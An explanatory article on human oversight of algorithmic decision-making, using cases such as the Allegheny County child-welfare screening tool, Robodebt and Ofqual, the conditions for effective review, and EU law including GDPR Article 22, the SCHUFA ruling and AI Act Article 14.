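# Human oversight of AI decisions and local control over where AI is used

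## What does it mean for people to oversee AI, and who decides that it is used?

Governments, employers and banks use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to guide the staff who make them. The systems sort job applicants, assess loan requests, check claims for benefits and estimate which children are at risk of abuse. Some apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others are trained models, which extract patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. Most people now mean trained models when they say AI. Both kinds make errors, which can lead to people losing their income or having a child taken away. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which people monitor the system, judge its outputs and have the power to change or stop them.

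Human oversight governs what happens once an AI system is running. Another safeguard, local control, applies earlier by giving the community where a system would operate the power to approve, limit or reject it. The community exercises this power through its council, agencies, schools or voters.

### When support turns into decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person. In decision support, the system gives a score or a recommendation and a human formally decides. The two are easy to distinguish in theory.

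Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a predictive model since August 2016. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the model is meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment". When someone reports a suspicion, a call screener enters the details and clicks to generate a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the model uses more than 100 factors for each child, drawn from 21 linked sources of records, including child protection files, publicly funded drug treatment and jail bookings. Staff see the highest score of any child in the referral. In the first version, the score reflected the chance that a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of a new report within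 two years if it did not. The second version, which replaced the first in late 2018, dropped the estimate of new reports.

The hotline is plainly decision support, but a tired screener could simply accept whatever number came up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The habit behind it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that it is running an automated system and to supervise it accordingly.

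Its main example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the rating. This is some evidence that they deferred to the tool, but they would also agree with it often if they checked each case carefully and it was usually right. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing what officers do when the rating is wrong.

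Staff do not always accept a model's recommendation. In Allegheny, the model flags its highest scores as "mandatory screen-in", yet over the life of the first version staff sent only 61 percent of those referrals to investigation, compared with 31 percent of low-scoring ones. In an early survey of the screeners, just 11 percent said they always used the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. They seldom changed their own view when it differed from the score, because they thought the model relied too much on a family's history and did not account for the context. These findings do not establish that the workers were right to depart from the score, but they do show that the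 label "decision support" reveals very little about a model's influence unless someone also examines what staff do.

### One score, three levels of decision

A family that comes to the hotline's attention is subject to decisions at three levels, and different people take them.

The case decision is whether to investigate a particular family. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 referrals, and a typical one took 30 to 60 minutes to process. According to *Frequently-Asked Questions*, supervisors make the decision after hearing the screener's recommendation, and they have full discretion whatever the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the tool in use, describes a slightly different process, in which the call worker decides and needs a supervisor's approval only to close a referral where a child's placement score is 18 or more. In both accounts a person can override the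 model's output, but the flag makes it slightly harder to decide against investigating.

The deployment decision is whether to use the system, and if so, where and on what terms. Here the county made that decision. Its human services department called for bids in 2014, received 15 and picked an academic team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The department held six meetings about the project. Three were open sessions, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Two outside ethicists reviewed the model, one of them from the same university as a member of the design team. The department published a response, and the county went ahead. Design, technology and two evaluations cost $1,185,424.

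At this stage, the county made several decisions that supervisors taking calls cannot change. It left race out of the model, though it conceded that other factors, such as criminal history, correlate with race. It set the "mandatory" threshold to catch as many children as possible who are at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. It withheld the score from the investigators who take over once a referral goes forward. It also chose not to show a score when the records contain only demographic information about everyone involved.

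The third level is setting standards that apply to many places at once. Pennsylvania requires immediate investigation of any report that meets its criteria for child protective services, so the tool's score cannot prevent an investigation in those cases. State rules also set how long old allegations stay on file. An unfounded report is removed after one year and 120 days, after which the model cannot use it. Both rules affect what the tool does, although neither is specifically about AI.

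North Carolina came close to regulating such tools directly. After a six-year-old girl died in Mecklenburg County, state reviewers looked at five reports about her household that county staff had screened out, and concluded that four had warranted investigation. Legislators responded with a bill that included a pilot programme for a state-validated risk model. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 280 (2025-2026)* (2026) lists four uses of the model that the bill barred: deciding to screen a report in or out, deciding whether a finding of abuse was substantiated, removing a child, and denying a family services. The bill also listed a hotline screening module among the ways to deploy the model. These provisions blur the familiar line between supporting a decision and making it, because it is unclear how a score could inform hotline screening without being used for the decision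 to screen. The House passed the bill unanimously, but Carolina Journal reported that the budget the governor signed on 7 July 2026 left out the risk-model programme, so the four prohibitions remained a proposal.

The federal government has so far encouraged the use of these models. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the national child welfare agency, promotes them and lists hotline screening first among their uses. North Carolina's bill would have put that decision off limits to them. In May 2026, ACF offered $6 million to state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics (ACF, 2026).

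The levels do not correspond neatly to tiers of government. The North Carolina General Assembly hosts an online summary, favourable to predictive models, that describes three Colorado counties that each run them and a single model that Idaho deployed statewide. In Idaho, then, the state decided to deploy the model. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found that child welfare agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C. had considered such tools and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them.

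### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

Organisations usually involve people in individual cases in one of three ways. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the first two to a gate and a switch, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A process with a gate produces no decision until the person acts, while a process with a switch runs by itself and its output takes effect unless the person redirects it.

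The Allegheny hotline has a gate, since no referral moves until a member of staff acts. This takes staff time on every case. At 30 to 60 minutes each, the referrals of 2017 come to between 7,900 and 15,800 hours of work, although much of that is taking the call and reading records, which staff would do without any score. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, told StateScoop that the tool saves time. An organisation that bought a system for speed will want to shorten the human step. Social media companies have shortened it a great deal, and the EDPS describes moderators who have seconds to judge an item that an automated filter has flagged. Someone who must click "approve" and does so without thinking is still at the gate, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person oversees anything. They go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role. The EDPS's definition is broader.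 It requires that a person monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene, which someone at a gate can also do.

Monitoring takes less work per case, because most outputs pass without human intervention. One operator can watch a whole fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. But the operator must watch continuously and have enough warning to act, which is sometimes impossible. A driver, for example, cannot veto emergency braking. Baum and Laux also take up a point that Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation, that the people left to supervise a machine get less practice at the task than those who used to do it, yet must handle its hardest moments. A looser form of monitoring, reading logs every week or month, takes few hours and can correct the system's future behaviour, but it does not undo decisions already made.

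If the Allegheny hotline used monitoring, a score of 18 would automatically open an investigation unless a supervisor cancelled it within, say, an hour. The "mandatory" flag brings the hotline slightly closer to this arrangement.

The remaining arrangement is to let the system decide and bring in a person only when someone appeals. This takes the least staff time, because nobody reviews uncontested cases. But it shifts work to the person affected, who has to learn that a system made the decision, understand it well enough to dispute it, and wait while the decision stands. The EDPS warns that people may not know they are subject to automated decisions. It asks organisations to explain each decision fully enough for the person to challenge it.

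A later hearing may also fail to examine the AI system. In Allegheny County, a judge decides whether to remove a child, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This is a serious check, but as of 2019 the courts had no access to the system's score. Parents could contest the removal but could not challenge the score that had helped to start the case.

### Local decision-makers and their powers

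City and county councils, public agencies, school districts, community boards and local electorates can all have some say over deployment. Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, in *AI Localism in Practice*, use the term "AI localism" for what such bodies do to govern AI in their own area. Their powers vary from place to place, and a higher level of government can often displace them. The main ones are these:

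- An agency that buys a system can set conditions in the contract, pay for an outside evaluation, or decline to buy.
- Approval laws make police or other departments get the consent of elected representatives before they acquire or use certain technologies.
- A council can ban a use outright, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it stopped its police and other city departments from using face recognition.
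- Land-use rules let a council or planning board decide whether and where a company may build a data centre.
- A public register lists the systems that local agencies run, so that residents can find out about them.
- Advisory boards of residents or specialists examine proposals and make recommendations, while the decision stays with the council or agency.
- Where the law allows a ballot measure, voters can settle the matter themselves.

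Marcucci and her co-authors do not assume that local means good. They cite Toronto, where a plan for Sidewalk Labs to gather data through sensors and cameras in a waterfront district drew heavy public criticism over who would get the data and why. The project ended in May 2020, amid that distrust and pandemic uncertainty. They also think national policy complements local rules by giving cities a common direction.

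Local control over whether a tool is used does not ensure good oversight of individual cases. Durham's police force chose its own tool, and the worry there was that its officers deferred to it. Local officials also don't always protect a reviewer's independence. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

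People can also oversee decisions without having local control. The North Carolina budget that dropped the risk model created a state team to re-examine county files when a new report concerns a child in a high-risk home. Counties must notify the team within two business days. They did not choose this extra review and cannot opt out, but the families concerned may well get closer human attention than before. Likewise, a supervisor in Idaho could read a file properly and disagree with the statewide model's score without a county vote on the model.

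### Where the two ideas came from

Limits on automated decisions go back to the first generation of European data protection law. Article 2 of France's 1978 statute, in the text before the Sénat, barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. It also addressed administrative and private decisions. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) explains that Article 15 of the European Community's 1995 data protection directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's current privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". An individual can invoke this protection against whoever made the decision, but it doesn't give the neighbours a say in whether the system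 should be used in their area.

In the United States, a coalition that includes the ACLU launched a campaign on 21 September 2016 for local laws on police technology. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* lays out the coalition's complaint that police departments in most cities acquired surveillance tools without the knowledge of the public or elected officials. The coalition proposed surveillance oversight ordinances, which let residents decide, through their city council, if and how the police may use such tools. San Francisco's ordinance included the first ban on face recognition by an American city, and New York City adopted an ordinance in 2020. By early 2025 the campaign counted 25 jurisdictions with such laws, covering more than 17 million residents. The count does not show how often councils have refused police requests to use these tools.

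## What does a reviewer need for oversight to be real?

A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline has full discretion to disagree with the model. An organisation can easily grant that discretion, but granting it doesn't ensure that the supervisor can use it.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that to do this reliably, a person needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks any one of these four conditions will fail, but the failure will look different depending on which is missing.

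### Four ways to fail

Causal power is the ability to change the system's operation or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of an admissions committee may only need the right to disregard a ranking. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS describes how, in 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but however expert and conscientious its members were, they could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

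Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the case to see that something is going wrong and what would prevent it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a thought experiment about Herbert, an HR executive with the final say on hiring. His company brings in an accredited system that gives no reasons for its recommendations. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and he rejects an applicant called April on its recommendation. He is attentive and well-meaning, and he could have hired her, but he had no way of knowing that he was discriminating.

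A person with self-control can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. This person has working controls, understands the vehicles and wants to prevent accidents, but the job is so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander. Real failures are harder to attribute to a single cause. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. One could attribute that to bad intentions, but US accident investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to keep the driver attentive.

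Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. Ordinary office pressure can have a similar effect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, the staff meant to check the notices had, in theory, the power and understanding to stop them. But management set volume targets, and many staff passed the notices without proper review.

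Sterz and colleagues point out that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control. They describe an effective reviewer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. So a reviewer who could not have prevented a harm is not to blame for it, even if preventing it was officially their job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

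The conditions are better for diagnosing problems with oversight than for measuring it. A reviewer needs "sufficient" knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues explain as enough to achieve the aims of the job, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer knows enough without some evidence that the reviewer prevents harm. They defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different things, but they do not say how much is enough in any setting. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding form of effective oversight is taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting and overriding errors is harder. The hardest is what they call synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

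### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an older account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. It applies to the whole arrangement of machines, staff, designers and rules, and does not assume that anyone reviews each case. They developed it for the debate on autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

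A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. This depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud model could have the same defect if it flagged the right people one year because of a feature that happened to accompany fraud that year, and its record would look excellent until circumstances changed.

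The relevant reasons don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the risk that a system responds perfectly to a person's immediate reasons but not to more distant ones. For example, a hotline tool might help a tired screener clear the queue but do little for the county's aim of protecting children.

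Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The condition can fail even when nobody intends misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do, so no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same split could easily occur between a software provider and a benefits office.

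Neither condition ensures a good outcome. On this account, a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame. Control in this sense makes someone answerable, whereas Sterz and colleagues want a reviewer who reduces harm.

Kozlovski objects that the tracking condition seems to assume that reasons settle what a system should do, when often they do not. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal. A system that must produce an output will still select an option, and the tracking condition gives no guidance on which one. Some decisions about families are plausibly like this, since the danger to a child and the harm done by an investigation have no common measure. When a supervisor departs from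 the score in such a case, it may be a mistake to ask whether the supervisor or the score was right.

### Deciding and correcting

The hotline supervisor has to decide each case and also catch the model's mistakes. Baum and Laux call deciding a constitutive role, like a gate, and catching mistakes a corrective role, like a switch. They see a difference in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto", because in the second the person's silence no longer blocks the decision. A well-known scale of automation puts the first one step below the second, as though the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

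Sterz and colleagues accept that one person may have to fill both roles, but they think this creates conflicts that designers need to address. They give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system's ranking. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable, the manager cannot do both jobs well.

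A person's place in the process also reveals little about how independent their judgement is. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a reoffending score against their own reading of the case could have. A clinician who has long used an intensive-care warning system may have learned to assess risk as the system does, and that habit persists even when they override an alert. Such a clinician has full formal power to correct the system but would struggle to notice what it overlooks.

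### From false assumptions to working conditions

In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers unsafe. Two concern the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual happens. Three concern the operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have appropriate intentions. The other seven concern how people and machines interact: that automation does not influence human judgement, that a supervised process is not automated, that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that operators have the means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

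The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* followed in May 2026 as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Together, the report and the checklist suggest what a reviewer needs in practice, starting with time.

The EDPS wants a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and rest periods for people who handle high-stakes or distressing cases. The time a case needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective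 and frustrating. They were happier with selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, though reviewers must first learn what those weaknesses are.

Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who can see only the output. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The operator cannot verify the machine's working in real time and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A reviewer who has information that the machine lacks is better off. For instance, a call screener who has just spoken to a worried teacher may know things that no county database contains.

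The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who see a high risk score become more alert to evidence that supports it. Making them take time to think about the case before deciding seems to reduce this effect, but it also makes them like the system less. Another option is to withhold the score until the reviewer has formed a view. The EDPS also wants organisations to test periodically how operators decide without the system.

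Herbert might have hired April if the system had given its reasons. The EDPS asks that systems explain the reasoning behind each decision in plain language and give a confidence score with each output, but it doubts that explanations reliably improve oversight. They tend to describe how a model handles routine cases, but reviewers most need help with unusual ones, and a simple, coherent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Examples of past failures may be more useful, and the EDPS wants reviewers' training to include them. Sterz and colleagues add that reviewers may need to understand a system's inputs as well as its outputs. A supervisor who learns that a score is based on a record about the wrong person can dismiss it without understanding the model.

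An override has to be usable when someone needs it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with inadequate training struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Poland's employment advisers were allowed to override the profiling algorithm, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS asks for override commands that are easy to reach and task descriptions that state the power to override. It also wants operators to have the authority to halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem.

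Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system is plainly responsible for the error, while one who accepts a wrong output can blame the system. The EDPS therefore wants operators to be able to stop a system without fear of reprisal, and wants inquiries into failures to look for causes across the organisation instead of a scapegoat. But it also wants organisations to record and analyse every override. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may not intervene if they doubt they can justify it. An organisation could reduce this bias towards agreement by also asking for reasons in a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

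The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its developers have dealt with the risks. This is sensible, but it means reviewers of an acceptable system will mostly see correct outputs, which makes their job harder.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no, that one answer is right, and that all errors are equally costly. The machine errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs, and spoils a share *f* of its right ones by overriding them. The error rate after review is then:

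*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The reviewer's override rate for wrong outputs must be more than 9 times the rate for right ones if the machine errs in 10 percent of cases, and more than 49 times if it errs in 2 percent.

To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the case properly, notice that the output is wrong, and act. Take an invented reviewer who looks properly at 80 percent of cases, notices half of the errors in them, and acts on 70 percent of the errors noticed. Then *c* = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. None of the three figures is terrible, yet nearly three-quarters of the errors get through. Suppose the same reviewer also spoils 2 percent of right outputs. For every 1,000 cases, the results are as follows:

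| | Machine errs in 10% of cases | Machine errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 28 | 5.6 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 18 | 19.6 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 90 | 34 |
| Review helps only if *f* is below | about 3.1% | about 0.6% |

The reviewer prevents a net 10 errors with the weaker machine but, working in the same way, adds a net 14 with the better one. This happens because the better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers that the reviewer can wrongly change.

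In practice the reviewer is unlikely to work in the same way. A good system's remaining errors may be less obvious, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare. Sterz and colleagues observe that reviewers can rationally turn to other tasks when a system has proved reliable, and that this can grow into carelessness. If the invented reviewer notices only a quarter of errors, *c* falls to 0.14, and with the better machine *f* must stay below about 0.3 percent. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies whose results fit this pattern. Combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not.

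Spoiling a right output also takes several steps, because the reviewer has to look at the case, doubt the output and act on the doubt. If the reviewer looks and acts at the same rates whether the output is right or wrong, those rates cancel out of *c*/*f*, and the ratio depends only on how often the reviewer doubts wrong outputs compared with right ones. Diligence and courage then increase the effect of review, but they cannot make harmful review helpful. For example, protecting reviewers from penalty will encourage bad overrides along with good ones unless the reviewers can tell the difference. This is a strong reason to give them independent information.

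The thresholds depend on the assumptions. Suppose that reviewers check only refusals of benefit, that 2 percent of these are wrong, and that correcting a wrong refusal does ten times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm. With *c* still at 0.28, review is worthwhile as long as *f* is below about 5.7 percent. An organisation can also send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers and a person chooses only if the set contains more than one. If 100 of the 1,000 cases contained 12 of the better machine's 20 errors, reviewing those 100 would be worthwhile as long as *f* was below about 3.8 percent, but the other 8 errors would go unreviewed.

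### Reasons beyond accuracy

One argument for oversight is that it can make decisions fairer even if it does not make them more accurate. In a child-protection trial described in *Better Together?* (2025), staff who worked with an algorithm produced smaller racial, ethnic, gender and socioeconomic disparities in investigations than the researchers estimate the algorithm would have produced alone.

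Another argument appeals to dignity. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some people hold that being killed by a machine violates human dignity however accurate the machine is. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* raises the possibility that similar reasons apply to end-of-life decisions, medical resources and social services. On most accounts, dignity requires a human to be the final link in the chain in a meaningful sense. That calls for a person in the constitutive role, not just a supervisor who could have intervened. One objection is that a reviewer who spends 15 seconds on a file hardly treats anyone with dignity. A harder objection to answer is that human review can add errors. In the invented example, the reviewer of the better machine produced 14 extra wrong decisions per 1,000, and a parent who wrongly lost a child would probably not be comforted that a person had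 made the mistake. The disagreement is about whether the state owes people individual consideration even when it leads to worse results, and comparing error rates cannot settle it.

Responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a reviewer than it first appears. Kozlovski argues that Herbert, who signed off on April's rejection, is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot explain it, and did not reveal a discriminatory character by signing off. Adding a person to the process did not make anyone responsible, and it can even help an organisation avoid responsibility. Ben Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. If the aim is legal responsibility, strict liability could achieve it without a reviewer by making the system's owner answer for malfunctions. But strict liability would not give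 April an explanation, which requires somebody to understand why the system rejected her.

A correct decision can still lack legitimacy. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. Human review and recourse help show who has authority over decisions and keep those decisions open to revision, so even very reliable AI would still need them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further, arguing that some public decisions are legitimate only if a human with authority takes part in making them, because an algorithm cannot bear responsibility. Having people write the rules is not enough, according to the paper, because no one could fully specify these decisions in advance, and whoever applies a principle to unforeseen circumstances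 is making the decision. This is a good reason to have a person decide whether to remove a child from their family, but it does not apply to calculating a payment from a fixed formula. Many decisions fall between these two.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a different objection, that debates about oversight concentrate on whether the judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement, when it matters at least as much whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A family that could not see or dispute the score would lack that ability even if the reviewer were conscientious. It might have the ability if it received reasons and a prompt appeal to someone who could change the outcome, even if nobody had reviewed the original decision.

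## What does the law require of human oversight?

When software is used to make decisions about people, lawmakers can protect them by requiring a human to take part, or by giving them reasons and an appeal afterwards. EU law does both, and for now most of the protection comes from one article of its data protection regulation, the GDPR.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has legal effects. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

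The EU's highest court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22, though worded as a "right", is a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations whether or not anyone complains. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights. Fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity,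 need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision if a person takes a real part before it is made, whereas a person who steps in afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that the article allows. An organisation that wants to avoid the article therefore has a reason to add a person beforehand with as little effort as it can. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017, which Rijo quotes as requiring meaningful involvement, "not a token review". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

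In some cases, no human reviews the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22 as one of the two legal grounds. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could get a driver's account permanently closed, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority examined the years 2018 to 2022 after 171 French drivers complained. Its deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

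People subject to a solely automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU court ruled in another case, C-203/22, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo adds that a company can no longer refuse just by citing trade secrets, and must put that claim to a regulator or court. The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions Article 22 covers, so a person whose file got a genuine but hurried human review may have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone refused by a computer alone.

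### When the score is the decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when one organisation calculates a score that another uses to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to its business customers. One customer refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

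The judges took the conditions of Article 22 in turn. The first requires a decision, a word the regulation does not define. Its preamble extends the word to a "measure" that significantly affects someone, and the court held that this was broad enough to include calculating a probability. The second requires the decision to be solely automated, which was easy to establish because everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people and the question concerned scores that its software produced automatically.

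The third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, was harder to meet because a score has no effect until somebody uses it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score on which the lender "draws strongly" plays a determining role and affects the person significantly, so producing it is itself a decision.

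The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to give OQ an explanation, but it generally would not have the information to do so.

The judgment combines automation at one organisation with an effect at another. A bank clerk who signs the refusal does not make the score any less automated, so the thing to investigate is how heavily the bank relies on scores, not whether the clerk's review was a token one. The ruling is therefore only as strong as the evidence of reliance, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only an input when it goes to one that often doesn't. SCHUFA must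 comply with the law but may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. A high refusal rate does not prove strong reliance either, since lenders, like Durham's police, may check each case and agree with the score.

The ruling allowed SCHUFA to keep producing credit scores only if one of the three exceptions applied, and the Wiesbaden court had to check whether German law provided one. The court already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

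### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems instead of individual decisions. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, credit scoring tools and recruitment tools. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Having a human sign off on the final decision does not exempt a system, so the Act covers decision support that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

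Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker
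- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These abilities correspond to some of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The last two give the overseer causal power, while the abilities to understand and interpret give epistemic access. The Act does less about self-control, because an overseer can know that people defer to machines and still defer at the end of a long shift. The list doesn't include fitting intentions, which a provider could hardly build into a product.

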